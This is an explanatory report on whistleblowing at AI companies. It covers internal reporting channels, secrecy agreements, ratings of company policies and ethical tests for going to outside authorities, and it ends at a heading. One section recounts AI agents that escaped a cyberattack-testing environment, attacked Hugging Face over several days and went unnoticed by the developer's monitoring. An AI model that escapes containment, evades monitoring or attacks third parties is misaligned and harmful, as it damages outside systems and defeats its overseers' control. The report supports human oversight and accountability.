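# How employees of AI companies can take safety concerns to outside authorities

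## What it means to take a safety concern outside the company

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them before release, and much of what they find never leaves the company. An employee who believes that a model is dangerous, or that the company handles it dangerously, can raise the matter with a manager, a safety committee or the board. If nobody there acts, the employee can go to a regulator, a legislature or some other public body. This is usually called whistleblowing. Most research on it deals with government agencies and older industries. AI staff are covered by a patchwork of laws, few of which were written with AI in mind.

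### The main terms

The standard definition of whistleblowing comes from *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), by the management scholars Near and Miceli. It counts current or former members of an organisation as whistleblowers if they disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to do something about them. A tester at an AI company who tells a state attorney general that managers hid a failed safety test fits this definition.

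Former employees can be whistleblowers, so an engineer can resign before reporting. A whistleblower must lack the authority to stop the practice, so a chief executive who cancels a dangerous release does not qualify. Neither does someone who dislikes a legitimate decision and suggests a better one. People whose duties include finding faults can be whistleblowers, but those duties do not protect them from retaliation. Near and Miceli mention a Defense Department auditor who complained of an involuntary transfer after he reported overcharging by a supplier of aircraft parts. Safety researchers at AI companies are in a similar position, because they are paid to find problems that managers may not want to hear about.

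An internal channel is any route for a concern that stays inside the company, such as a manager, a hotline, a safety committee or the board. A researcher uses one when she writes to the safety committee about a model that deceives its testers. Scholars disagree on whether using an internal channel counts as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli say it does, while Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* favours keeping the two separate. There is less dispute that the great majority of employees who report anything tell someone inside the organisation.

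An outside authority is a body that the company doesn't control and that can investigate it or take action against it. One example is California's attorney general, who can subpoena documents from OpenAI. A newspaper is not an outside authority in this sense, because it can publicise a danger but cannot compel the company to do anything.

A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish an employee for making. Whether a report qualifies depends on what it is about, who receives it and what grounds the employee has for believing it. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes California's general whistleblower statute as covering reports of lawbreaking made to a government agency or within the company. An engineer in San Francisco is therefore protected if she has reasonable grounds to believe that her employer is breaking a safety law and reports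 it to a state agency. She may lose that protection if she posts the same facts on social media.

The remaining term, dominant coalition, helps explain why an internal report can fail even where the company has good procedures on paper. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), the organisation theorists Richard Cyert and James March argued that only individual people have goals. *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons, 2019) quotes their description of the business firm as "basically a coalition without a generally shared, consistent set of goals". The coalition's members bargain over what the firm will do, and they often exchange policy commitments for one another's support. James Thompson added the phrase "dominant coalition" in 1967. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Who Really Governs and How* (2019), Thompson thought that where many people hold some power, an organisation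 cannot decide anything unless an inner circle forms, usually informally.

The dominant coalition is this inner circle, the people whose combined power determines what the organisation does, regardless of its organisation chart. At an AI company it might consist of the chief executive, the head of research and a large investor, who agree on a release date before the safety committee has met. Its membership differs between companies, so outsiders have to identify it case by case. Nonprofit Quarterly lists eight common patterns, including a board that actually governs and an executive team whose decisions the board merely approves. The list is based on research on nonprofit boards and experience advising them, so it can help outsiders know what to look for at AI companies, but it doesn't show how often each pattern occurs there.

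*Bringing Politics Back In* (Levinthal and Pham, 2024) draws on an older argument by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik that a coalition in power can write the procedures and design the information systems that keep it in control. An internal channel for safety reports is one of those procedures. The people who decide where a report goes, who reads it and how long they may take are often the people whose plans it would upset. Pfeffer and Salancik proposed measuring how entrenched a coalition is by how big a problem has to become before the organisation responds.

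### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing the models' skill at cyberattacks. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. California reports that OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only after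 Hugging Face told it about the attack.

OpenAI's published accounts complicate that last point. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) stated that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the company's later technical report, which gives a sequence that fits both versions. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July staff found evidence that their own agents were the intruder. OpenAI therefore traced the attack to itself, but only after the victim had stopped it and made it public. *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Insurance Journal, 2026), citing Reuters, also puts OpenAI's discovery well after the threat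 was over.

### Why outsiders depend on employees

Hugging Face could see the attack but could not tell who was behind it. OpenAI had the records that tied the attack to a test at the company, and the people who could read them.

Outsiders are usually in this position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, reviewed what the public can learn about the most capable models. It found "systemic opacity" in key areas and listed safety practices, security practices and testing before release among the subjects with too little public information. A company runs most such tests on its own computers and chooses which results to publish. It may have commercial reasons to keep quiet about a security lapse that no customer has noticed. Unreleased models are the hardest to learn about, because no customer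 or independent researcher can try them. OpenAI described one of the models in the Hugging Face attack as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release.

Outsiders do have other sources. A company can invite them in, as OpenAI did when it let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the incident (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A subpoena doesn't require the company's consent, but the lawyers who draft it need to know what to ask for, and the company may resist. The California Attorney General, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that it answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) dates the lawsuit to 16 November. According to the complaint,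 OpenAI did admit, in response to questions from the Attorney General's office, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

An employee can report a concern to an authority before anyone is harmed, and without the company's permission. The employee can also tell investigators which documents exist. Bommasani and colleagues list whistleblower protection among the main ways to make the industry more transparent, along with outside evaluation and published information.

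Employees themselves see only part of what is happening. Forlini reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert even the researchers running the test. For some days, then, there may have been no one at the company with anything to report. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The California Attorney General alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. If that is right, an attentive engineer could have found those signs.

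### The path of a report

Near and Miceli treat whistleblowing as a process made up of four decisions. The observer decides whether the practice is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the practice, and then whether to punish the person who reported it. An employee who gets no satisfaction inside can go through the cycle a second time with an outside body, which then has decisions of its own to make. For an AI company the whole path looks like this:

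1. Someone notices a danger. People are readier to call a practice wrong when the evidence is unambiguous and the practice conflicts with the organisation's own stated values. A model that misbehaves in one test run out of fifty may leave even its testers unsure.
2. That person reports it inside. Many observers never do. They have to think the matter serious, know where to take it and expect some good to come of it, and they weigh what it may cost them.
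3. Managers ignore the report or overrule it. If they fix the problem instead, the matter ends here and nobody has a reason to go further. They may also sit on the report for months, which leaves the employee unable to say whether they have refused.
4. The employee reports it outside. This takes an authority that accepts such reports, and an employee willing to risk a job and perhaps a lawsuit.
5. The authority verifies the report. At this stage the report is only a tip, and the employee may be mistaken. Officials need access to the company's records and enough technical knowledge to understand them.
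6. The authority acts. It needs a legal power that fits the danger, and officials prepared to use it before the model is in use or the harm is done.

An employee who is overruled may still be wrong. Near and Miceli point out that a practice that looks illegitimate to one group of employees may seem "perfectly correct to the dominant coalition", because its members apply different rules or know something the employees do not. Either way, the disagreement will remain unresolved unless somebody with power over the company looks at it.

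The chain fails if any step fails. Five of the six steps are tasks that someone has to carry out, while the third is the reason for going outside. If each of the five tasks had an 80% chance of success, independent of the others, the whole chain would succeed about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a chain of fairly reliable steps can be unreliable overall.

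The links also affect one another, because employees consider what a report is likely to achieve before they make one. Near and Miceli cite a survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, published in 1981, which was sent to 12,000 randomly chosen federal employees and answered by about 65 per cent. About 80 per cent of respondents put the prospect of getting something done among the two considerations that mattered most in deciding whether to report, while about 40 per cent chose protection from retaliation. Later studies of people who had filed complaints found a similar pattern. Their willingness to file again was correlated with whether they thought managers' attitudes had changed, but not with whether they had suffered retaliation. These were government employees more than forty years ago, whose jobs and risks differed from those of an AI engineer holding company shares. But if AI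 employees reason similarly, an authority that cannot verify or act on reports will also receive fewer of them, however well the law protects people who report.

### Lawbreaking, and danger that breaks no law

Near and Miceli's definition covers immoral and illegitimate practices as well as illegal ones. They consider a practice legitimate when the organisation's members and society accept the organisation's authority to engage in it. That acceptance can change even if the law doesn't. For example, some firms once required employees to buy the firm's products, until employees would no longer accept it.

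Many whistleblower statutes are narrower than the everyday meaning of "whistleblower", so an employee who relies on that meaning may wrongly expect to be protected. LawAI gives the example of a company whose own tests show that a model, with a little manipulation, will give very effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to warn the government. Unless the release breaks a law or regulation, California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, does not protect that employee from dismissal, though it would protect a colleague who reported a much smaller danger that did break a rule. LawAI wrote this before California passed SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI that narrows the gap by covering some reports of catastrophic danger.

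The same distinction matters for trade secrets. Test results and details of a model's design may well be trade secrets, and an employee who wrongly discloses one can face a civil suit or criminal charges. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The employee in LawAI's example could therefore also lack this immunity. The distinction can also limit what the authority receiving the report can do, since an official who enforces existing rules may have no power over a danger that no rule covers.

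Employees cannot always tell whether the conduct that worries them is unlawful. California argues that OpenAI's conduct around the Hugging Face attack was unlawful under general statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. To be protected by section 1102.5, an engineer who had spotted stray agents in the weeks before the attack would have needed reasonable grounds to believe the same thing, months before the state's lawyers argued it.

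## Internal channels and secrecy agreements, and where a concern gets stuck

Most employees who report a danger tell someone inside the company first, so a developer's internal channels determine how many concerns have to be taken outside. The leading developers have similar channels on paper but differ in how much they publish about them. At least one, OpenAI, promises less to an employee who reports an unsafe model than to one who reports fraud.

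### From the manager to the board

An employee with a concern usually starts with a manager. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) recommends normal working discussions for most safety concerns because evaluating them takes a lot of context. The manager probably knows the project well but may also have promised to finish it by a certain date.

A hotline is a telephone line or website, often run by an outside vendor, that takes reports on anything from harassment to fraud. Most let people report anonymously. OpenAI's Integrity Line also lets the Compliance team send questions to anonymous reporters without learning who they are.

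Some developers have a separate channel for reporting breaches of their safety frameworks, the documents where they state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

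Bigger decisions may go to a safety committee. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can override its advice. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to do this. A committee's review also works only if colleagues wait for its decision. Two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan, described a 2022 case in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had tested a GPT-4 version of its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board approved the model. Microsoft first denied this, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee reported it and the press took an interest.

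The board is the highest level inside a company that a concern can reach. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the company, is part of the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI. When an employee escalates a safety concern under the 2026 policy, the Compliance team decides whether to send it to that committee.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI first published its policy, then three pages long, in October 2024 and replaced it with a thirteen-page version in January 2026. Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Otherwise, outsiders depend largely on codes of conduct and on companies' answers to surveys, including the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Google DeepMind told the institute in 2026 that nothing had changed since its 2025 answers.

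| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is public | Full policy | Policy on RSP breaches; the general policy is internal | Google's code of conduct; other policies are internal | Code of conduct, which summarises an internal policy |
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and other service providers | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners | Current and former employees, contractors, research partners, suppliers | All Meta personnel |
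| Safety matters covered | Any good-faith concern that a model or product could cause harm | Suspected RSP breaches | Framework breaches, and credible concerns that break no specific policy | Framework breaches and catastrophic danger, under a protocol still in development |
| Who receives a safety report | Managers, Compliance or the anonymous line | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Board members, an ethics officer, legal, HR and others | A governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
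| Promised follow-up | Misconduct: acknowledgement in 2 working days, update in 30 days. Safety: notice when the review ends | Reviewers credited no deadlines | Acknowledgement in 7 days, updates in 30, outcome in 90 | Reviewers credited no deadlines |

OpenAI's policy defines a safety concern broadly. Its examples include weak safeguards, gaps in testing and new capabilities that create new risks, so an employee does not have to show that anyone broke a rule. The company also assures staff that they may go to an outside authority without telling it first, and mentions the California Attorney General's hotline as a place to report potentially catastrophic safety problems. However, the policy lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct.

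Google DeepMind claims the most generous timetable and says that employees may go to regulators if it misses its deadlines. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the internal policies. The institute's scorers gave Google no points for acknowledging reports within a week and two points out of ten for giving feedback within three months.

Microsoft is not among the nine companies in the index, but the Future of Life Institute names it, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as a large company that is open about its internal reporting system. Its arrangements for AI risk are less clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. On the criterion of having an executive in charge of risk, Microsoft scored 25% because its framework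 mentions a similar role without describing it in detail.

### How reviewers rate the policies

The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. The table compares its 2026 results (the last three columns) with those in its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| | Overall, 2025 | Overall, 2026 | AI-specific provisions | Investigation | Monitoring of the system itself |
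|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Musk's company xAI scored 1.0 both times, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. The companies do best at stating which concerns they accept and worst at showing how they handle them. None of the nine earned a point for measuring whether its system works, for example by tracking retaliation or asking people who raised concerns whether they were satisfied.

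These scores depend on what companies disclose, since an item with no information gets zero. Meta answered the survey in 2026 but not in 2025, which may account for much of its rise. Some scores are also hard to reconcile with the policies. OpenAI received zero for anonymous two-way communication, although the Integrity Line offers it, and full marks for deadlines that apply to misconduct but not to safety concerns. Little can therefore be concluded from the 0.3 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

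In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any leading developer. By its count, the new version at least partly meets eight of the thirteen recommendations AIWI made on the old one. AIWI still found no appeals process, no clear independence from the legal department and executives, and no binding language that would let an employee enforce the promises in court.

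In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign, now with more than 35 signatories, to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and then data on how well their systems work. So far, Anthropic has published its RSP policy, which AIWI notes is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. OpenAI expanded its whistleblowing policy, but told AIWI it had begun the revision before receiving AIWI's comments. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published full policies.

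No AI company has published data on the results of its internal whistleblowing channels. AIWI's *AI Companies* page cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases, so asking AI companies for such data is not unusual.

### Where a concern stops

Some concerns never enter a company's internal reporting system. AIWI interviewed current and former staff of leading AI developers and found that a large share did not know or understand their company's system. One person told AIWI that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Even a well-drafted policy does not help employees who are afraid to look it up. AIWI gives no figures, however, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity may be warier than their colleagues.

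A concern can also go to the person who made the decision it is about. Meta's planned protocol would send every report to the Chief AI Officer, among others. If an employee thinks that Meta is about to release a dangerous model, the Chief AI Officer is likely to want to release it. Anthropic directs RSP reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the RSP. That officer will understand the report, but may already have approved the practice it criticises. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave both Anthropic and Meta a score of zero on whether they have a separate channel for reports about senior executives.

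Companies could reduce this problem by giving the review to someone with no stake in the release, but few commit to that. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal audit, which means independently checking whether a company follows its own rules. They also found most frameworks unclear about who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

Under OpenAI's policy, a concern can stop even when everyone follows the procedure. When an employee reports misconduct, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether someone broke a law or policy. For a safety concern, Compliance consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this is "not considered a formal investigation".

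Suppose a tester thinks the safeguards on a new model are too weak to stop people from using it to plan a cyberattack. The Safety Advisory Group has seen her results and senior leaders have approved the release. Compliance can then close the matter without deciding whether the safeguards are strong enough, because the right people considered the right information.

The tester complained that the decision was wrong, but the procedure covers only whether it was properly made. Only somebody with authority over the leaders could answer her complaint, and Compliance does not have that authority. OpenAI does have a reasonable argument for this approach. Experts disagree about safety in good faith, a compliance officer is in a poor position to overrule them, and a company has to settle arguments at some point to release anything.

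Finally, an employee who reports a concern may never learn the outcome, which leaves little basis for deciding whether to go outside the company. OpenAI promises to tell someone who reports anonymously that a safety review has ended, but it sets no deadline and does not promise to give reasons. AIWI notes that the policy also lacks the monthly updates that California law now requires for some reports. In the 2026 ratings, only Google earned points for letting employees appeal, and it got five out of ten.

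### Evidence that internal systems can work

The best evidence that internal reporting helps comes from other industries. Since 2002, US law has required companies listed on the stock market to have an internal reporting system, but a company can comply without encouraging anyone to use it. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies, using data from NAVEX, the largest hotline vendor and the one Anthropic uses for anonymous reports.

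Stubben and Welch examined whether companies with more internal reports go on to have more legal trouble or less. A large number of reports might mean that a company has many problems, or that managers hear of problems early and fix them before anyone sues. After controlling for other differences between companies, Stubben and Welch found that those with more reports had fewer government fines and lawsuits and paid smaller amounts. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, an increase of one standard deviation in the use of a reporting system was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1% less in total settlements. The link was stronger over three years.

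This is a correlation, so the reports may not be reducing the lawsuits. A company whose managers listen to staff may receive more reports and also treat people better in other ways. The researchers could not read what employees had written, so they could not tell how serious the reports were.

It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to concerns about dangerous AI. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 16% concerned business integrity, such as bribery and falsified records, and 8% concerned workplace safety. In most of these cases, the company has a rule, and someone can establish whether an employee broke it. An engineer who reports that a model might deceive its users is asking managers to judge an uncertain risk and possibly delay a release. Fines and lawsuits are a poor measure of whether such reports succeed, because a company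 can run a serious risk for years without being sued.

Many executive teams told the study's researchers that their goal was to receive no reports. As NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* points out, a company can achieve this by not telling employees that the system exists. So if an AI developer published the statistics that AIWI wants, a count of zero safety reports would prove little unless the developer also showed that staff knew of the channel and trusted it.

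### Secrecy agreements and the 2024 OpenAI episode

An employee who gives up on internal channels may have signed a contract that restricts what they can say outside the company. A confidentiality agreement forbids sharing information that the company has not made public. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even when the facts are true and already public. AI companies also pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar claims on the company's value. Employees usually earn this equity over several years, a process called vesting. If a contract lets the company cancel vested equity, a former employee who speaks out can lose pay for work already done.

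*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes how OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms, with no end date, or lose their vested equity. A former safety researcher who signed could not have criticised OpenAI, even by repeating what newspapers had already reported.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He expected to lose his equity, which The New York Times later reported was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

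The terms became public in May 2024 and caused an outcry. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them. It told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. The assurance covered Kokotajlo. A few weeks later, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks.

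Kokotajlo's case is unusual because it became public. People cannot easily complain about such agreements after signing them, and the agreements often forbid signers even to mention them, so outsiders cannot count those who signed and kept quiet. The pressure tends to be greatest on the longest-serving employees, who usually have the most equity to lose and know the most.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. Their letter described overly restrictive employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, a summary of the Post's story. The whistleblowers alleged that staff could have faced penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators, and that the company made staff waive their right to government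 rewards for some tips. This accusation was more serious than the one in May because it concerned reports to the authorities as well as public criticism.

OpenAI now describes narrower terms. It told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses can restrict some public statements but exempt reports made internally or to regulators. It uses non-disparagement clauses only where it and an employee have each agreed not to criticise the other. Google DeepMind gave a similar answer about confidentiality in 2025. In July 2024, Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements.

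Meta still enforces a non-disparagement agreement that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, signed when she left. She later wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and each breach could cost her $50,000. The institute thinks this undermines Meta's whistleblowing policy, which looks reasonable on paper.

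### What a contract can and cannot forbid

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A competitor would gain a lot from a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or from the details of its training. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection for whistleblowers, warn that an overly broad law might let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to rivals without being punished. Secrecy can also help keep people safe. If a test shows how to get a model to help with a biological weapon, publishing the full results would give the method to anyone who wanted it.

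A company can therefore lawfully forbid staff to give trade secrets to a competitor or post them online. It can often also pay departing employees to promise not to criticise it. However, the Future of Life Institute notes that the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces employees' right to organise, ruled some of Meta's earlier non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses illegal because they were too broad. The law the board enforces does not protect supervisors, so it excludes many senior researchers.

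A contract cannot lawfully stop an employee from reporting to the SEC. An SEC rule bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact the agency about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The federal immunity for employees who disclose trade secrets to report a suspected violation of law also applies regardless of what the contract says. California's SB 53 also bans contracts that prevent certain employees of large AI developers from reporting catastrophic danger to the authorities.

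These rules leave gaps when the danger involves no violation of the law and SB 53 does not cover the employee. Bullock and Arnold think a court might refuse to enforce a secrecy agreement against a genuine whistleblower in such a case, but an employee cannot count on it. They add that the threat of a lawsuit may keep people quiet even if the company would lose. To find out whether a clause is valid, an employee has to pay a lawyer or break the clause and risk a lawsuit, while the company can leave it in the contract at almost no cost.

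## When an employee should go to an outside authority

An employee who knows what her contract allows still has to decide whether going outside the company is right. Philosophers have debated this since the early 1980s, mostly with engineers and dangerous products in mind. One standard case is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. The philosophers' tests for when going outside is right need some changes before they fit AI.

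### De George's conditions

The best-known test comes from the philosopher Richard De George, whose wording Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces. De George offers it as a rule of thumb. Employees of large companies may go public about an unsafe product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors; and
3. having got no satisfaction there, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

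They have a duty to go public only if two further conditions hold:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

The extra conditions for a duty make sense given what whistleblowers risk. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes that they often face demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison, and asks whether whistleblowing is therefore beyond the call of duty. On De George's view, employees have no duty to take those risks if their warning will persuade no one or change nothing.

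De George's condition that employees first exhaust internal channels causes the most trouble when applied to AI. Google DeepMind promises an outcome within 90 days, and OpenAI sets no deadline for safety concerns. If a release is two weeks away, an employee who follows De George strictly might not speak out until the model is already in use.

On the night before the space shuttle Challenger was launched in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. According to *Engineering practice and engineering ethics*, NASA managers challenged the analysis and objected that it amounted to new launch criteria on the eve of the flight. The launch went ahead and seven astronauts died. No board could have reviewed the decision overnight. A requirement that employees try internal channels first would be more sensible if it covered only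 those that can respond before the harm occurs.

The harm condition also needs adjusting. De George refers to harm that a product "will" do, but an AI tester can usually only estimate a probability. Read strictly, the condition would not be met by a model with a 2% chance of helping someone kill thousands of people, although few people would call that risk acceptable.

The evidence condition is reasonable for someone about to publish, but too strict for someone writing to a regulator. The documents usually belong to the company, and impartial experts may disagree about what a test result means. A regulator with the power to demand records can collect evidence that the employee lacks, so she needs to provide only enough to justify an investigation.

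The last condition, strong evidence that a warning would succeed, makes an employee's duty depend on how capable the authorities are. If no regulator can act on a warning and publicity is unlikely to stop the release, the employee has no duty to give one. This seems fair to the employee, but it also means that appeals to conscience cannot make up for weak regulators.

De George's defenders do not treat his list as exact. *Ethics and the organizational person* identifies a serious logical problem in his position but defends its spirit, which accepts that necessary and sufficient conditions have limits. The article also argues that engineers have no greater duty to protect the public than any other employee in a similar position. If so, an accountant at an AI company who finds falsified test results has the same reason to report them as the person who ran the tests.

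### Davis's complicity theory

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) argues that theories like De George's don't fit what we know about whistleblowers. Whistleblowers suffer much more than people are usually morally required to when helping strangers. Some reveal wrongs that threaten no further harm, and many fail to prevent the harm they warn about. Davis tests his own theory on the case of Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who testified to the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster. Boisjoly's testimony could not save the astronauts, yet most people would say he was right to give it.

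Defenders of the older view reply that whistleblowing is justified when it meets their conditions, but may also be justified in other cases. A case like Boisjoly's would then show that the theory is incomplete, which is less serious than being wrong.

Davis bases the duty to disclose on the whistleblower's own part in the wrong. He observes that whistleblowers "are generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal" (quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*). Jing summarises the resulting rule in *Speaking Truth to Power?*: members of an organisation ought to disclose its wrongdoing if doing so avoids their complicity in it. Complicity is wrong in itself, so the duty does not depend on what the disclosure achieves.

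Davis's theory works well when a company deceives people. Suppose a tester finds that a model will help with cyberattacks, and the company publishes a safety report that draws on her work but omits the finding. She has helped to mislead the public, perhaps without meaning to. Under Davis's theory, she ought to correct the record even if she can't show that anyone will be hurt or that a regulator will respond. De George's theory would allow her to stay silent.

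The theory is less useful when everyone is honest. If managers have read the tester's results and sincerely think the model is safe enough, it is unclear what wrongdoing the tester would be complicit in, though the model may be just as dangerous. The theory also places little obligation on an engineer on another team who discovers the danger by chance and has no part in the project. And someone whose only aim is to avoid complicity might resign quietly, which would leave the danger in place.

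A third approach, which Jing attributes to Ceva and Bocchiola, treats reporting as part of the job. On this view, whistleblowing is a way for an organisation to correct itself, and each member is answerable for how the others perform their roles. This fits a safety researcher's work fairly well. Jing objects that the approach assumes a transparent organisation that already functions well. An employee who has to consider going outside probably no longer believes she works for one.

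For AI, the harm-based test is the better guide to whether a report is worth making, as long as it includes serious risks and the time available. Complicity gives people who worked on a model an additional reason to report.

### The order of recipients in the Right to Warn letter

Neither philosopher helps much in choosing between a regulator and a newspaper. Employees of AI companies have tended to try internal channels before going outside. They did so in all six cases the AI Whistleblower Initiative examined in which the whistleblower's name is known.

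The most detailed proposal from AI employees themselves is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter of 4 June 2024. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of them current or former OpenAI staff and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk, and will not take away vested equity in response to such criticism.
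2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let staff raise concerns with any of these bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the fourth principle, once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. If it fails, they may disclose confidential information publicly, but no more than necessary. Until such a process exists, they remain free to go public immediately. The European Union's whistleblower directive also generally makes public disclosure the last step, with an exception for imminent danger.

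Unlike De George, the signatories do not require an employee to go to the board before contacting a regulator. Their process would take a concern to the board, regulators and an independent body, which would save time when a release is close.

By this standard, employees at the leading developers seem free to go public now. OpenAI's anonymous line, for example, leads to its Compliance team, which falls far short of a verifiably anonymous route to all three bodies. But the letter is only a request to companies, so it would give an employee no defence in court.

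### The case against going outside

Disclosing trade secrets or details of dangerous capabilities outside the company can cause harm, though mainly if someone publishes them. LawAI suggests that a government office set up to receive reports securely would address some of the industry's concern about trade secrets.

Even when no confidential information leaks, a false alarm can delay a useful product, damage the reputations of colleagues who did nothing wrong, and take up time that officials could have spent investigating a real danger. A few well-publicized false alarms may also make it harder for the next person to be taken seriously.

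Safety work also depends on people writing down their doubts, and they may stop if they expect their words to reach a state attorney general. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes a related problem, in which employees censor themselves when outside reviewers check whether a developer follows its own rules. Some may fear breaching a confidentiality agreement, and others may hold back because employees benefit from a release or a rise in the company's value. The paper's proposed remedies include anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear explanation from managers of what confidentiality agreements cover.

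Closing off outside authorities might not protect candour, though. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that strong channels and support for whistleblowers could help companies hear of problems early and lead fewer people to take their fears and documents elsewhere. A company whose staff trust its internal process therefore has less to lose from a right to report outside.

### The unilateralist's curse

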